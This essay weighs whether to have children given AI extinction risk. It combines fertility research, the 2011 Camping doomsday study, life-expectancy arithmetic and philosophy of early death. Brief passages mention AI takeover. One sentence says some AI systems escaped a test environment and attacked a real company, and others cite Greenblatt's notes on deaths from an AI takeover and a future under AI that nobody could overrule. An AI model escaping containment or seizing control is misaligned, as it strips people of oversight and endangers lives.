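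*Artificial intelligence faces a fertility test*, published by Faster, Please!, describes a study of the same question by the economists Christos Makridis and Clara Piano, covering more than 140 countries over two decades. They used Gallup polls to measure the share of people in each country who are "thriving", meaning they rate their lives highly and expect them to improve. People have more children in countries where a larger share are thriving, even after accounting for income, education, marriage and women's employment.

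That alone does not show which causes which, since having children might itself make people hopeful. Makridis and Piano therefore looked at optimism that spreads from abroad. When people in one country become more optimistic, people in countries where they have many Facebook friends can become more optimistic too, and the local economy is unlikely to be the reason. A rise of ten percentage points in thriving, measured this way, goes with roughly 7% to 9% more births. In a country where women have 1.6 children on average, that is 0.11 to 0.14 more children per woman.

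The method works only if friends abroad affect births through optimism alone, but they might also pass on ideas about family size or share in the same economic upswing. And people who are thriving feel good about their own lives, which has little to do with whether they expect humanity to survive. But if the estimate is right and also holds in reverse, even an unusually large loss of optimism, ten points across a whole country, would reduce births by less than a tenth.

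### Whether AI already affects births

Some writers expect fear of AI to have the same effect. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that welcomes technological progress, argues that AI could lower birth rates by making people more pessimistic about the future before it makes anyone richer. It cites polling in which 57% of American voters said AI was advancing too fast and only 18% were optimistic about its long-term effect on society. The worry it describes is mostly about jobs. A general sense that work has become less secure may be enough to make a couple postpone having a child, even if neither of them loses a job.

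The Straits Times' *Why so few babies?* describes a study by Daniele Vignoli, a demographer at the University of Florence, and his colleagues. They found that people's sense of their future prospects influenced the decision to become a parent as much as their current job did. Those prospects included whether they thought they could find another job at similar pay. The University of Padua's *Few children?* reports an experiment in four countries that found political crises, economic crises and war can also influence such decisions.

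The Straits Times names AI among the causes of uncertainty, along with trade, immigration, climate change and the cost of housing. Its main example shows how hard it would be to separate these causes. Raleigh Rivera and her husband put off a child they had planned for five years. The reasons she gave included wildfires, home prices, racial profiling and unvaccinated classmates, but not AI. Births in the United States have fallen by about 23% since 2007, and the decline began long before most people had an opinion about AI, so a further fall by itself would be little evidence that AI was the cause.

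Neither article establishes that AI has prevented any births. The alarm of September 2026 is also too recent to show up in birth figures. A couple who changed their plans that month would affect births in June 2027 at the earliest, and demographers would then have to distinguish them from couples who changed theirs for other reasons.

### The doomsday experiment

People can say that the world may end without acting as if they believe it. In May 2011, four economists had a rare chance to measure the difference. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, had announced that God would take the saved to heaven on May 21 and leave everyone else to suffer until the world was destroyed in October. His network, Family Radio, had spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date.

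Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, reasoned that a true believer would have no use for money after May 21. They set up a table outside Camping's Bible study on the two Sundays before that date. For comparison, they approached Seventh-day Adventists, who believe in a Judgment Day but refuse to set a date for it. The final sample had only 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists.

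Each participant saw 50 amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Coin tosses decided whether their choices would count. If they did, a researcher drew one of the 50 amounts at random. If the participant had circled it, they got a check for that amount, dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they got $5 immediately. Because the draw did not depend on the answers, nobody could gain by misstating their preferences. A nonbeliever who circled every amount above $5 would get about $79 on average if their choices counted.

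The median Adventist wanted $7 in four weeks to give up $5 now, which is ordinary impatience. All but one of Camping's followers chose $5 now over even $500 in four weeks. If they were as patient as the Adventists and did not mind risk, the later payment was worth *p* × $500 × 5/7 to them, where *p* is the chance they saw that the money would still be worth having. They preferred $5, so *p* was below 1.4%. Under these assumptions, they were at least 98.6% sure that the world as they knew it would end.

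Distrust of the researchers is an unlikely explanation, since the Adventists accepted the same delayed checks. But the sample may not represent all of Camping's audience, because about half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form, and some thought the exercise was too much like gambling. Ethics rules prevented the economists from offering sums large enough to be coercive, so nobody knows whether the followers would have turned down $5 million.

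On the evening of May 21, members of an online forum for believers began looking for errors in the calculation. One proposed midnight in Jerusalem as the correct time, and when that passed, another pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. They kept revising it until May 23, when Camping announced that the judgment had taken place spiritually. Many followers conceded that he might have been wrong about the date or about how visible the event would be, but they kept the belief itself.

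### Testing one's own belief about AI

The same kind of choice can help someone find out whether he believes his own P(doom), but four weeks is too short a wait. If he puts the chance of extinction within 20 years at 50%, spread evenly over the period, then, leaving interest and impatience aside, he should ask for only about one cent extra to wait four weeks for $5. To wait the full 20 years, he should want $200 for every $100 he gives up now, because he thinks he has only a 50% chance of being alive to spend it. If he put the chance of extinction at 10%, he should want about $111, and at 1%, about $101.

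Someone who sincerely puts the risk from AI at 10% would live much like everyone else, because the difference between $100 and $111 is so small. Their mortgage and pension are therefore weak evidence for the common accusation that people who fear AI don't really mean it. Only someone who claims a risk of 50% or more has something to explain if none of their long-term choices reflect it, and even they have good reason to prepare for the half of cases in which they grow old.

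Passing such a test shows only that a belief is sincere. Camping's followers passed it almost perfectly and were wrong. A couple who would give up a great deal because of AI learn from the test how strongly they believe in the danger, but they still have to ask where the belief came from.

To guard against what happened on the forum, a worried person can also write down in advance what he expects to see by a certain date if he is right, and what would make him lower his estimate. The prediction has to be about something that would happen before the catastrophe, because survival alone is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. He might predict that AI systems will take over most AI research by 2029, or that companies will lose control of a system again and fail to contain it. If he would keep the same estimate whether or not these things happened, he is treating it as the followers treated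 theirs.

### What failed predictions prove

Camping's date for the end of the world passed, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. Such failures are a good reason to be cautious about anyone who announces a catastrophe with certainty. They are a weaker reason to think an AI catastrophe won't happen, though many people conclude from them that predictions of doom are always wrong and that this one will be too.

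One difficulty is that no one would be left to write the history of an extinction. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, noticed a similar problem during the missile crisis. Stricker's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes his recollection of the military arguing for actions whose one merit was that, if they proved mistaken, "no one would be around at the end to know".

A hypothetical example shows how the record of past warnings can mislead. Suppose 1,000 planets each receive ten warnings of extinction. If each warning has a 1% chance of being right, about 904 planets survive all ten. If the chance is 20%, only about 107 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find that all ten warnings were false alarms. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians could still treat their own survival as evidence that their planet is one of the safer ones. Either way,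 ten false alarms out of ten are much weaker evidence of safety than they would be for a danger that left survivors.

This defence applies only to predictions of extinction. If hundreds of millions of people had starved, as Ehrlich predicted, billions would have survived to record it, so his failure counts fully against him and against methods like his. People who warn about AI also make many predictions that anyone can check, about what systems will be able to do, how they will behave in tests and what will happen to jobs. Those who have been right deserve more attention, although being right about capabilities does not make a person right about extinction.

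Near misses are another source of evidence that survivors can use. Robert McNamara, who was US defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, thought the world had been lucky to avoid nuclear war. Counting the crisis simply as a false alarm would be a mistake, because a danger can be real even when the harm doesn't happen.

The warnings also rest on different kinds of evidence. Camping, who had suggested September 1994 as a possible date in an earlier book, dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, took a biblical day to stand for a thousand years, and added seven thousand years. Ehrlich started from real population growth but underestimated how much farmers and plant breeders could increase the food supply. Nuclear weapons exist and work, so the uncertainty is about whether anyone will use them. AI systems also exist, and some have already escaped a test environment and attacked a real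 company, but the last steps to extinction rest on argument. As with the famines Ehrlich predicted, people may find a remedy that the forecasters did not foresee.

When a warning is discredited, people should undo only the increase it caused in their estimate of the risk. Suppose a couple raised their estimate from 2% to 10% because of a warning, then learned that the people behind it would have issued it whether or not there was a danger. They should return to 2% rather than drop to zero, because a warning that would have been issued either way is not evidence of safety.

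## What a child born now could expect

A 10% chance of extinction is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into years of life. Suppose that a child would otherwise live to 80, and that the danger from AI lasts only for the first 20 years. Extinction could come at any point in that period, so a child who died in it would die at 10 on average. Where *p* is the probability of extinction, the expected length of the child's life is:

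(1 − *p*) × 80 + *p* × 10

If a child has a 10% chance of dying at age 10 in an AI catastrophe and otherwise lives to 80, their life expectancy is 73 years (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10). With a 1% chance it is 79.3 years, and with a 50% chance it is 45.

At a 50% risk, half of all children would die at about 10 and the other half would live to 80. No child would die in middle age under these assumptions, though parents may imagine that when they hear that the average lifespan is 45 years.

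### If the danger does not end

The danger may last longer than 20 years. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, if it has not happened already. A 10% chance over 20 years means a hazard rate of about 0.53% a year. If the rate *h* stays the same for life, the chance that the child is still alive at age *t* is e^(−*ht*). Adding up those chances over 80 years gives an expected life of (1 − e^(−80*h*)) / *h* years.

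| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Expected years if the danger ends after 20 years | Expected years if it lasts for life | Chance of reaching 80 if it lasts for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3 | 78 | 96% |
| 10% | 73 | 65 | 66% |
| 50% | 45 | 27 | 6% |

The two assumptions give results about a year apart at a 1% risk and 18 years apart at 50%. The gap is larger at 50% because a 50% chance of everyone being killed in each 20-year period leaves a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four periods.

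Which assumption is better depends on what kind of danger AI is. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "transition risk" for a danger that comes with a change, such as the arrival of AI that surpasses people, and ends when the change is over. A state risk, by contrast, builds up for as long as a situation lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. People who give high estimates of AI risk mostly have a transition in mind. They may be wrong about that, since companies could keep building more powerful systems for decades, and each could fail in a new way.

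The first calculation would still be roughly right if the danger shrank greatly instead of disappearing. If the hazard rate fell by 90% after 20 years, the child could expect to live about 72 years at a 10% risk and 42 years at a 50% risk.

A 20-year estimate is more misleading if the danger comes late. Someone who expects superhuman AI only in the 2050s might put the chance of extinction at 1% in the next 20 years and 30% in the 20 after that. If a catastrophe in the second period came when the child was 30, on average, and the danger ended after those 40 years, the child could expect to live about 64 years. That is nine years fewer than in the 10% row above, even though the 20-year estimate is ten times lower. It would therefore help a couple reassured by a low estimate to find out whether the forecaster expects AI to be safe or expects it to develop slowly.

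The 80-year life is a round number. Xu, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in the United States, 2024*, put American life expectancy at 79.0 years, assuming that 2024 death rates apply throughout a person's life. The ONS, Britain's official statistics agency, makes projections that allow for future improvements in mortality, under which girls born in the United Kingdom in 2024 can expect to live to 90.2 and boys to 86.9. A 10% chance of extinction in the first 20 years would reduce the boys' figure to about 79, roughly the same as the American figure without any AI risk.

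### How the risk compares with other dangers to children

At the death rates Xu and colleagues report, about 1.1% of American children would die before they turned 20. A 1% chance of extinction would roughly double that risk, and a 10% chance would multiply it by about ten.

A 10% chance over 20 years would expose a small child to about the same yearly risk of death as Americans in their mid-fifties. At 50%, the child's yearly risk would be about that of people in their late seventies. At 1%, it would be a little lower than the risk Americans aged 15 to 24 already face.

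In much of the world, children today face a risk of dying young that is close to the middle reference probability. UNICEF's *Child survival* reports that 71.2 of every 1,000 children born in sub-Saharan Africa die before they are five, and its *Child and youth mortality age 5–24* reports that 33.9 of every 1,000 five-year-olds there die before they are 25. Together, that means about 10% of children there die before 25, compared with about 5% worldwide. In 1990, when many of today's prospective parents were small, one child in 11 worldwide died before the age of five. Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) found in *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* that this death rate has since fallen by 60%, but is still 57 times higher in the country with the highest rate than in the country with the lowest.

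Further back, a child's chance of dying young was close to the highest reference probability. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) reports that 40% of Swedish children born in the mid-eighteenth century died before age 15. The figure was about 45% in France and about half in Bavaria. Researchers found an average of 49% across 17 hunter-gatherer societies.

These estimates are uncertain but probably too low, because many records left out babies who died soon after birth. Population growth provides a rough check. If couples have four children each and all of them survive to have four of their own, the population doubles every generation. Couples in the past often had more than four, yet populations hardly grew, so a large share of the children must have died young. In 1950, one child in four still died before 15. The share is now about 4% worldwide, ranging from about 0.3% in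 the safest countries to 15% in Niger.

A 50% chance of extinction would thus bring a child's odds of growing up back to about what they were for most of history. The past was still worse for children. About a quarter of newborns died in their first year, whereas a child killed by AI would have lived ten years on average. Those who grew up in the past also had a harder and shorter adulthood. At one Iron Age site on Mallorca, life expectancy at birth was 23 years, compared with 27 in the table's worst case.

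Parents in earlier centuries did not necessarily judge such odds acceptable, since they had little reliable contraception and could not wait for a safer time. Having several children also made them less likely to lose every child, which would not be true in an extinction. If each of six children has an independent 50% chance of dying young, the chance of losing all six is less than 2%. If there is instead a 50% chance of extinction, the chance of losing all six is also 50%, although the parents would die as well.

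### An ordinary life, or one without paid work

Even at a 50% risk of extinction, a child would have about an even chance of growing up, and life could then take very different forms. Julia Wise, a mother who takes the danger seriously, admits that she mostly pictures her children going to college and having jobs, "but with better phones". In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, she lists four other possibilities: AI kills or incapacitates many people, wars and pandemics become more common, nobody lacks anything and people perhaps live on as computer uploads, or something happens that she has not imagined.

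Even if change is slow, she feels a bit like a parent in 1750 training a child as a blacksmith or shoemaker when factories are coming. But she also points out that 1750 was too early to stop teaching those trades, because factories took a long time to replace them, and her own children still go to school.

*Would you have a baby in 2024?* quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In it he put the worry about work more starkly, asking when the last person was born who would "ever grow into being employable at intellectual labor", and suggested 2016 or 2020. If he is right, a child born now will never be employable at intellectual work.

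Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 or by 2098, depending on how the question was worded. A child born in 2026 will be 16 in 2042 and might never have a career if full automation arrives by then. If it arrives in 2098, the child will be 72 and could already have retired.

The economist Tyler Cowen expects strong AI to spread through the economy more slowly than many people in AI do. In *Human life in a post-AGI world*, he notes that the United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity well. He doubts that strong AI will take that long, but he is convinced it will take more than a year or two. That should reassure someone who has a job now more than the parents of a newborn, because the child will not look for work for about 20 years.

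If there were no paid work, income would be the first concern. Workers can now refuse a bad offer because employers need them. People no employer needed would lose that power, and even if one government supported them well, a later one might cut that support. For parents who fear their child will be poor, politics therefore matters as much as AI.

The other concern is whether a life without a career can be a good one. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman, a philosopher who once dreamed of making discoveries, considers whether it would be an irreparable loss if machines made all the important ones first. He writes that part of him would like to believe it would be, but he has come to think otherwise. He thinks what comes of a discovery, including the joy it brings, matters more than who made it first.

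Most people never make a famous discovery, and many find little meaning in their jobs. Children and pensioners live without paid work, and plenty of them are happy. Unemployment makes many people miserable today, but they lose income and standing while their neighbours keep both. If nobody had a job, that comparison would disappear, though people would still need something worth doing. Cowen thinks they will have plenty, and expects them to be exhausted by too much meaning in their lives. He may be too optimistic, but parents who conclude that a child without a career cannot have a good life are making an assumption that no AI forecast contains. Wise passes on a friend's advice to keep children from building their self-image around a career.

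### Disempowerment

The reference probabilities leave out disempowerment, which could also kill many people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that if AI systems with their own goals took over, a large share of people would die but extinction would be unlikely. He calls the notes speculative.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects a sharper split, with either relatively few deaths or human extinction. Their disagreement shows another way an average can mislead. An expected death toll of 50% could mean that half of all people are certain to die, or that there is an even chance that everyone will. The child's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but a child who survived would lose about half the people he knew in the first case and nobody in the second.

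Counting only deaths leaves out most of what an AI takeover could mean for a child. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years, and a further 10% chance that AI takes control and kills a quarter of humanity. If survivors live to 80, the extinction risk alone gives the child an expected life of 73 years, and adding the takeover risk lowers it to about 71. But the child would also have a 7.5% chance of living out their life under AI systems that nobody could overrule. Life expectancy doesn't measure whether that life would be good, bad or even worse than death.

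### A much longer life

The hopeful futures can distort the calculation even more. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, led to medicine that stopped ageing. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and he calculates that people who kept that death rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average.

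He uses this figure to ask whether building superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, their life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%. The case for accepting a risk above a third therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing.

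Bostrom's calculation concerns what humanity should build and leaves out people who do not exist yet, so a couple cannot use it to decide whether to have a child. But they could include the same 1,400-year life in their own calculation. The next table shows the result if the danger ends after 20 years.

| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Expected years with no chance of a 1,400-year life | With a 1% chance | With a 10% chance |
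|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 | 93 | 211 |
| 10% | 73 | 86 | 205 |
| 50% | 45 | 58 | 177 |

A 1% chance of the very long life more than offsets a 10% chance of extinction, raising the child's expected life from 80 years to 86. If the chance of the very long life is 10%, the child's expected life is 177 years even with a 50% chance that everyone dies. A couple who reason this way no longer need to care much about the danger, but their conclusion depends almost entirely on a technology that does not exist. If the good outcome were a life of 100 years, a 10% chance of it would add only two years to the expected life.

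Counting later years for less would limit the effect. Bostrom also uses a discount of 3% a year, which makes an 80-year life worth about 30 undiscounted years and a 1,400-year life about 33. But the same discount makes a year at age 50 worth less than half as much as a year at 20, which is an odd way for parents to value their child's life.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the approach behind its calculation one possible component of a more complex ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. One can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still share Haggstrom's reaction, because a high average does not help the people who die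 in the bad outcome.

A couple can imagine 100 children and divide them among the futures they think possible, rather than rely on an average. In one invented example, ten die with everyone else at about the age of 10. Five live under AI systems that people cannot overrule, 30 never have paid work, and 50 have fairly ordinary lives. The last five live for 1,400 years. If the other 85 reach 80, the average lifespan is 139 years, though none of the 100 is likely to die at that age. Without the five very long lives, the average is about 73. If leaving those five out changes the couple's decision, they are relying on the future for which they have the least evidence.

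## Whether a life that may be cut short is worth starting

Worried parents think most about the ten children in that example who die at about age 10. Suppose one of them has been happy and dies quickly, without warning. Her parents can call her death a terrible loss and still ask whether it would have been better not to have her.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise writes that someone who will have a reasonably happy life is better off living and dying early than never being born. She is unsure about babies, but most children seem to her to be having a good time by the age of one or so. She therefore thinks even another 5, 10 or 20 years would be very worthwhile for her own children. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose advice to people worried about AI appears in *Should you have children?*, says he too would "much rather exist for a bit than never exist at all".

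Wise admits that there is little good data on children's happiness. She relies partly on surveys in which people are happiest when young and when old, though one of her readers objects that other analyses show happiness falling steadily with age. A steady fall would support her argument even more, but these surveys mostly cover adults, and extending their results back to three-year-olds is guesswork. She also relies on her experience of watching children, which is decent evidence that they enjoy themselves.

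### Hope and meaning

In December 2022, a member of the online forum LessWrong who writes as Yoreth asked whether too little time was left before advanced AI to have children. Yoreth had always expected to want them. *Should you have children?* records that Yoreth worried about more than a child's early death. Yoreth thought that "the joy of childhood seems inextricable from a sense of hope for the future", so the happiness of a child without a future might be false and meaningless even while it lasted.

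Most respondents disagreed. The parent of a toddler remembered being happy as a child with books and games, without thinking about the future. Another respondent, who was among the most pessimistic about AI in the discussion, was having a child that year. This respondent thought Yoreth was badly wrong about most children and took offence on their behalf, because the idea treats a child's ordinary day as worth less than an adult's. Others argued that every life ends, and the universe probably will too, so if an ending made happiness meaningless, nobody's happiness would ever have counted.

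That last reply proves less than it seems to. Yoreth could accept that all lives end and still think a life has to reach a certain point before its parts make sense, just as a novel that breaks off in the second chapter disappoints even a reader who enjoyed the first. But on that view, the problem with a short life is what it lacks, and the happiness in it is still real. A three-year-old's pleasure in laughing at a wet dog doesn't depend on a belief about 2045, so nothing that happens then can show it to be mistaken.

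An older child does have beliefs about the future. One critic imagined a child learning that her parents had never expected her to drive a car or have a first kiss, and thought she would feel that someone had played a cruel joke on her. The critic also said that no one sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Both points are strong against parents who are nearly certain of catastrophe, but much weaker against parents who put the risk at 10%, because they expect their child to live long enough to drive.

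### What an early death takes away

Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) is the classic statement of the deprivation account, which holds that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because it takes away the good things more life would have contained. Being dead is not an unpleasant condition, and few people mind that they did not exist before they were born.

In "Death", Thomas Nagel compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Most people find only Keats's death tragic, because he lost many years that Tolstoy had. Yet hardly anyone concludes that Keats should not have been born. His death was a great loss because his life was good and would probably have continued to be.

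Worried parents easily confuse the value of a life with the badness of the death that ends it. In the earlier example, the early death made the child's life worth 80 less than a full one, but the short life was still worth 20. That 20 already excludes the missing years, so subtracting 80 from it to get −60 would count their loss twice.

Nagel also asks how realistic a possibility has to be before missing it is a misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people are not always harmed by what deprives them of something. A mole loses nothing by being blind. One might likewise argue that a child born into a doomed world never had a long life to lose. Nagel answers that being inevitable does not make a bad thing harmless. Six months of agony would be just as bad if everyone were bound to die that way.

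He adds that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, which helps to answer Yoreth. If AI one day makes very long lives possible, everyone who died before then will have died young by the new standard, including people who died at 90 after a life they loved. It would be absurd to say that none of those lives was worth starting, so a life can be worth starting even if it is shorter than it might have been.

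But the deprivation account supports only part of Wise's claim. Nagel thinks that we are all fortunate to have been born, but that not being born is not a misfortune for anyone. Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. The philosopher Jeff McMahan likewise holds, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, that existing can be good for a person but cannot be better for them than never existing, because never existing would not have been worse for anyone.

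McMahan imagines a choice between two possible people, one who would die at 60 and one who would die at 80. He says that letting the shorter-lived one exist is not bad for anyone and is, if anything, good for that person, who receives the "existential benefit" of a life worth living. Wise's claim is safer if limited to the point that a short, happy life can be good for the child who has it. Whether that good gives anyone a reason to create the child is a separate dispute.

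### Why the youngest may lose least

If death is bad in proportion to the good life it takes away, the youngest victims lose most. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, finds this hard to believe because it would make death a greater misfortune for a fetus at 28 weeks, which he thinks has only just begun to exist, than for a teenager. He also objects to health research that ranks deaths this way, because it implies that saving very premature babies should come before saving a larger number of ten-year-olds.

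On his own view, the time-relative interest account, the size of the misfortune depends on how much good life is lost and how strongly the individual at the time of death would have been connected to the person who would have enjoyed it. These connections are ones of memory, desires, beliefs and character. A newborn has almost none of them to herself at 40, so her own stake in the life she loses is small.

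The table applies this to a person who would otherwise live to 80. The percentages are invented, and each stands for an average over all the years lost.

| Age at death | Years lived | Years lost | Connection to the lost years | Years lost, weighted by connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 20% | 15 |
| 15 | 15 | 65 | 60% | 39 |
| 25 | 25 | 55 | 80% | 44 |
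| 60 | 60 | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The weighted loss rises through childhood, peaks in early adulthood and then falls, which is close to how most people grieve. In *The Badness of Dying Early*, Broome also defends the intuition that an infant's death is less bad than a young adult's, but he finds problems in McMahan's explanation and offers another. *When is death worst for you?* (2009) considers an account based on the desires and projects that death thwarts. On this account, adults usually lose more than small children because they have more under way.

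John Broome's main objection, as McMahan reports it, concerns three possible lives. The first has three periods worth 1, −1 and 4. The second has three periods worth 1 each, and the third ends after a single period worth 1. The first life is better than the second, since it adds up to 4 instead of 3, and the second is better than the third. But if the individual in the first period is only weakly connected to herself in the last, the coming −1 may matter more to her than the distant 4, and it would seem better for her to die after the first period. The third life would then be better than the first, which makes the ranking circular.

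McMahan replies that the circle mixes two kinds of judgement. The first two judgements compare whole lives. The last is about what an individual has at stake at one moment, and it does not make the life that ends at that moment the best of the three.

Prospective parents need the same distinction. The figure for a death at five is low because a five-year-old has less of a stake in the decades she would lose, not because dying at five is better than dying at 25. A child who dies at five has had only five years of life, and a parent deciding whether to start that life has to consider what those years contain.

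Pain is different from death, because a weak connection to the future doesn't make it hurt less when it comes. McMahan describes a fetus that doctors can save, but whose life would then consist of a few mildly pleasant weeks, some neutral years and months of intense suffering before death. He thinks saving it would be wrong, although the fetus has almost no present stake in avoiding pain so far ahead. A slow catastrophe could therefore be terrible for a child whom a quick death would have harmed comparatively little. Wise says that she assumes the worst case is death, and that anyone undecided should think harder than she has about dystopia or torture.

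### Whether childhood is more than preparation

The value of a child's early years depends partly on whether childhood is good only as training for adult life. If it is, a child who dies at ten spent her life preparing for an adulthood she never reached, and those years were wasted.

Several philosophers hold that childhood is good in itself, not only as preparation for adulthood. Anca Gheaus argues that children have some valuable abilities to a greater degree than adults, and she thinks it is valuable to have a time when one has no settled self and is still trying things out. Samantha Brennan points to goods such as unstructured play and physical affection, which are good for a child regardless of how they shape the adult that child becomes.

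A sceptic can answer that people would not want to remain children. Nagel describes a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented baby. The man has everything he now wants, yet almost everyone would call the injury a catastrophe for him. But Nagel adds that an actual contented baby is not unfortunate, so a condition that is a misfortune for an adult can still be good for a baby.

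Patrick Tomlin argues that if the same standards of wellbeing apply to children and adults, children come out worse off, and if different standards apply, nobody can compare the two. The first result need not trouble parents, because a year that is less good than an adult's may still be a good one. The second is a problem for anyone who values a full life at 100 and a childhood at 20, because the 20 is meaningless without a common scale. A couple could still judge that the childhood was good, which is enough to say that the short life was worth living, but they could not say what fraction of a full life's value it had.

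Parents also influence how much of a childhood is spent preparing for adulthood. Wise tries to be "more grasshopper, less ant" by hugging her children more, giving them more fun and travelling with them even when they miss school. She keeps them in school partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would not be happier at home. A child who spends her evenings being drilled for university entrance has more to lose by dying young than one who spends them in the garden, because the drilling was meant to benefit her later. Moderate changes do little harm if the world carries on, so they make sense even at a 1% risk.

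### What depends on humanity continuing

Extinction differs from an ordinary early death because nobody is left afterwards. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how much that would matter to people who lost no years themselves. In his first thought experiment, a person knows that she will live a full life but that the earth will be destroyed thirty days after she dies. His second comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, so everyone alive will die at a normal age but no one will be born after them.

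Scheffler expects that many people in these situations would lose heart. A researcher seeking a cancer cure that may take decades would have little reason to continue the work. He thinks people would also lose heart in activities with no such distant goal, perhaps including art and scholarship, because they see what they do as part of a continuing human history. If he is right, much of what adults value depends on strangers who will be born after their own deaths.

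The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, replying in the same book, thought the damage would be more limited and that music and friendship, for example, would keep their value. Wise quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible, human things such as reading, playing tennis or bathing the children. One of her readers suspected that survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki would find this too simple. But each of the activities Lewis lists can be finished in an evening.

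Almost nothing a small child does, such as building a sandcastle, needs future generations to make it worthwhile. Scheffler's argument therefore hardly applies directly to a child of three or four. But her parents do have long-term projects, and she may be affected if they become withdrawn or frightened because they think those projects are pointless. A parent in another LessWrong discussion agreed that it is bad to raise a child amid extreme anxiety, and this harm would be real even if the catastrophe never came.

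School-age children are less protected. In the film *Annie Hall*, which Scheffler discusses, a boy stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, and it would be much less funny if he had read that the end might come before he left school.

The people in Scheffler's examples, though, are certain of extinction, and much of the examples' force depends on that certainty. A cancer researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance of there being patients to cure. Her work loses perhaps a tenth of its expected benefit, which is hardly a reason for despair. At 50%, a teenager would have to consider seriously whether to begin a long training, but there would also be an even chance that she would need it.

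### What children say about it

When Wise asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans do not last much longer. *Should you have children?* mentions a parent in a discussion two months earlier who had asked their children, aged nine and seven, the same thing. The children said they were very glad their parents had had them, even if everyone died in the next few years. The two reports may describe the same family.

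Such answers are limited evidence. Few children would tell a parent that they wish they had never been born. Wise also says that her children do not really grasp anything worse than the pandemic, so they may not have understood what they were accepting. And no child can compare her life with not existing, because nobody has experienced that.

McMahan's work suggests that being glad about a past decision does not show that it was right when it was made, because people become attached to whatever made their lives what they are. He imagines a woman of 60 who would have achieved more and had better relationships if she had gone to a different university. She is still glad she went where she did, because the people she loves are part of the life she actually had. He adds that if a person's later gladness were a moral reason to bring it about, it would also be a reason not to use contraception,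 since a great many people who were never conceived would have been glad too.

Parents need to know whether the life is good for the person living it, and a child who says she is glad to be alive is still some evidence that it is. She could have said no, and some people do. One of Wise's readers wrote that they and millions of others wished they had never been born, and another replied that billions disagree. Anyone who counts the happy answers has to count the unhappy ones too. Teenagers with a fatal illness would give better evidence than healthy seven-year-olds, because they know what they are losing and have lived with that knowledge.

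### Death at 5, 15 and 25

The case that a short life can be worth starting is simplest for a child who dies quickly at five. Most of her happiness did not depend on what came later, and she had few plans for death to interrupt. She did not need hope for the future to enjoy herself. Her life was limited, but it is hard to say of a particular child who was plainly having fun that her childhood was only preparation and therefore wasted.

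By 15 she has had ten more years, most of them probably good, though she has spent many school days on things that were supposed to help her later. She can also read the news, so her parents can no longer count on her not knowing what she could lose. Yoreth's worry is serious here, because a teenager's happiness often includes looking forward to something, and one who became convinced that the world was ending could lose part of that happiness years before anything happened. This does not make her life bad on the whole.

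The reference probabilities cover 20 years, so they leave out a death at 25, but such a death matters to people who expect the danger to come late. On McMahan's account, the loss is close to its greatest at that age. *When is death worst for you?* adds that coming close to a great success and losing it at the last moment seems more tragic than dying before one could begin. But by 25 the person has probably had a whole childhood, friends, some independence and perhaps a love affair. Parents are right to think that they would lose more if their child died at 25 than at five. That does not mean the longer life was less worth starting, because the extra loss comes largely from how much the person had come to care about her life.

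## Whether taking the risk wrongs the child

Parents can wrong a child by having her, even if her life is worth living. A drunk man who drives a friend home wrongs her by risking her life, even if they arrive safely and she enjoys the ride. Similarly, a child born now could complain that her parents wronged her by having her after reading the warnings about AI, whether or not an AI catastrophe happened.

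### What the child would have had instead

An act usually counts as harming people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The driver could have done something better for the friend, such as calling a taxi, but it is harder to name something better that the parents could have done for their child. As McMahan explains in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit, parents who conceive at a different time have a different child, because it grows from a different egg and sperm.

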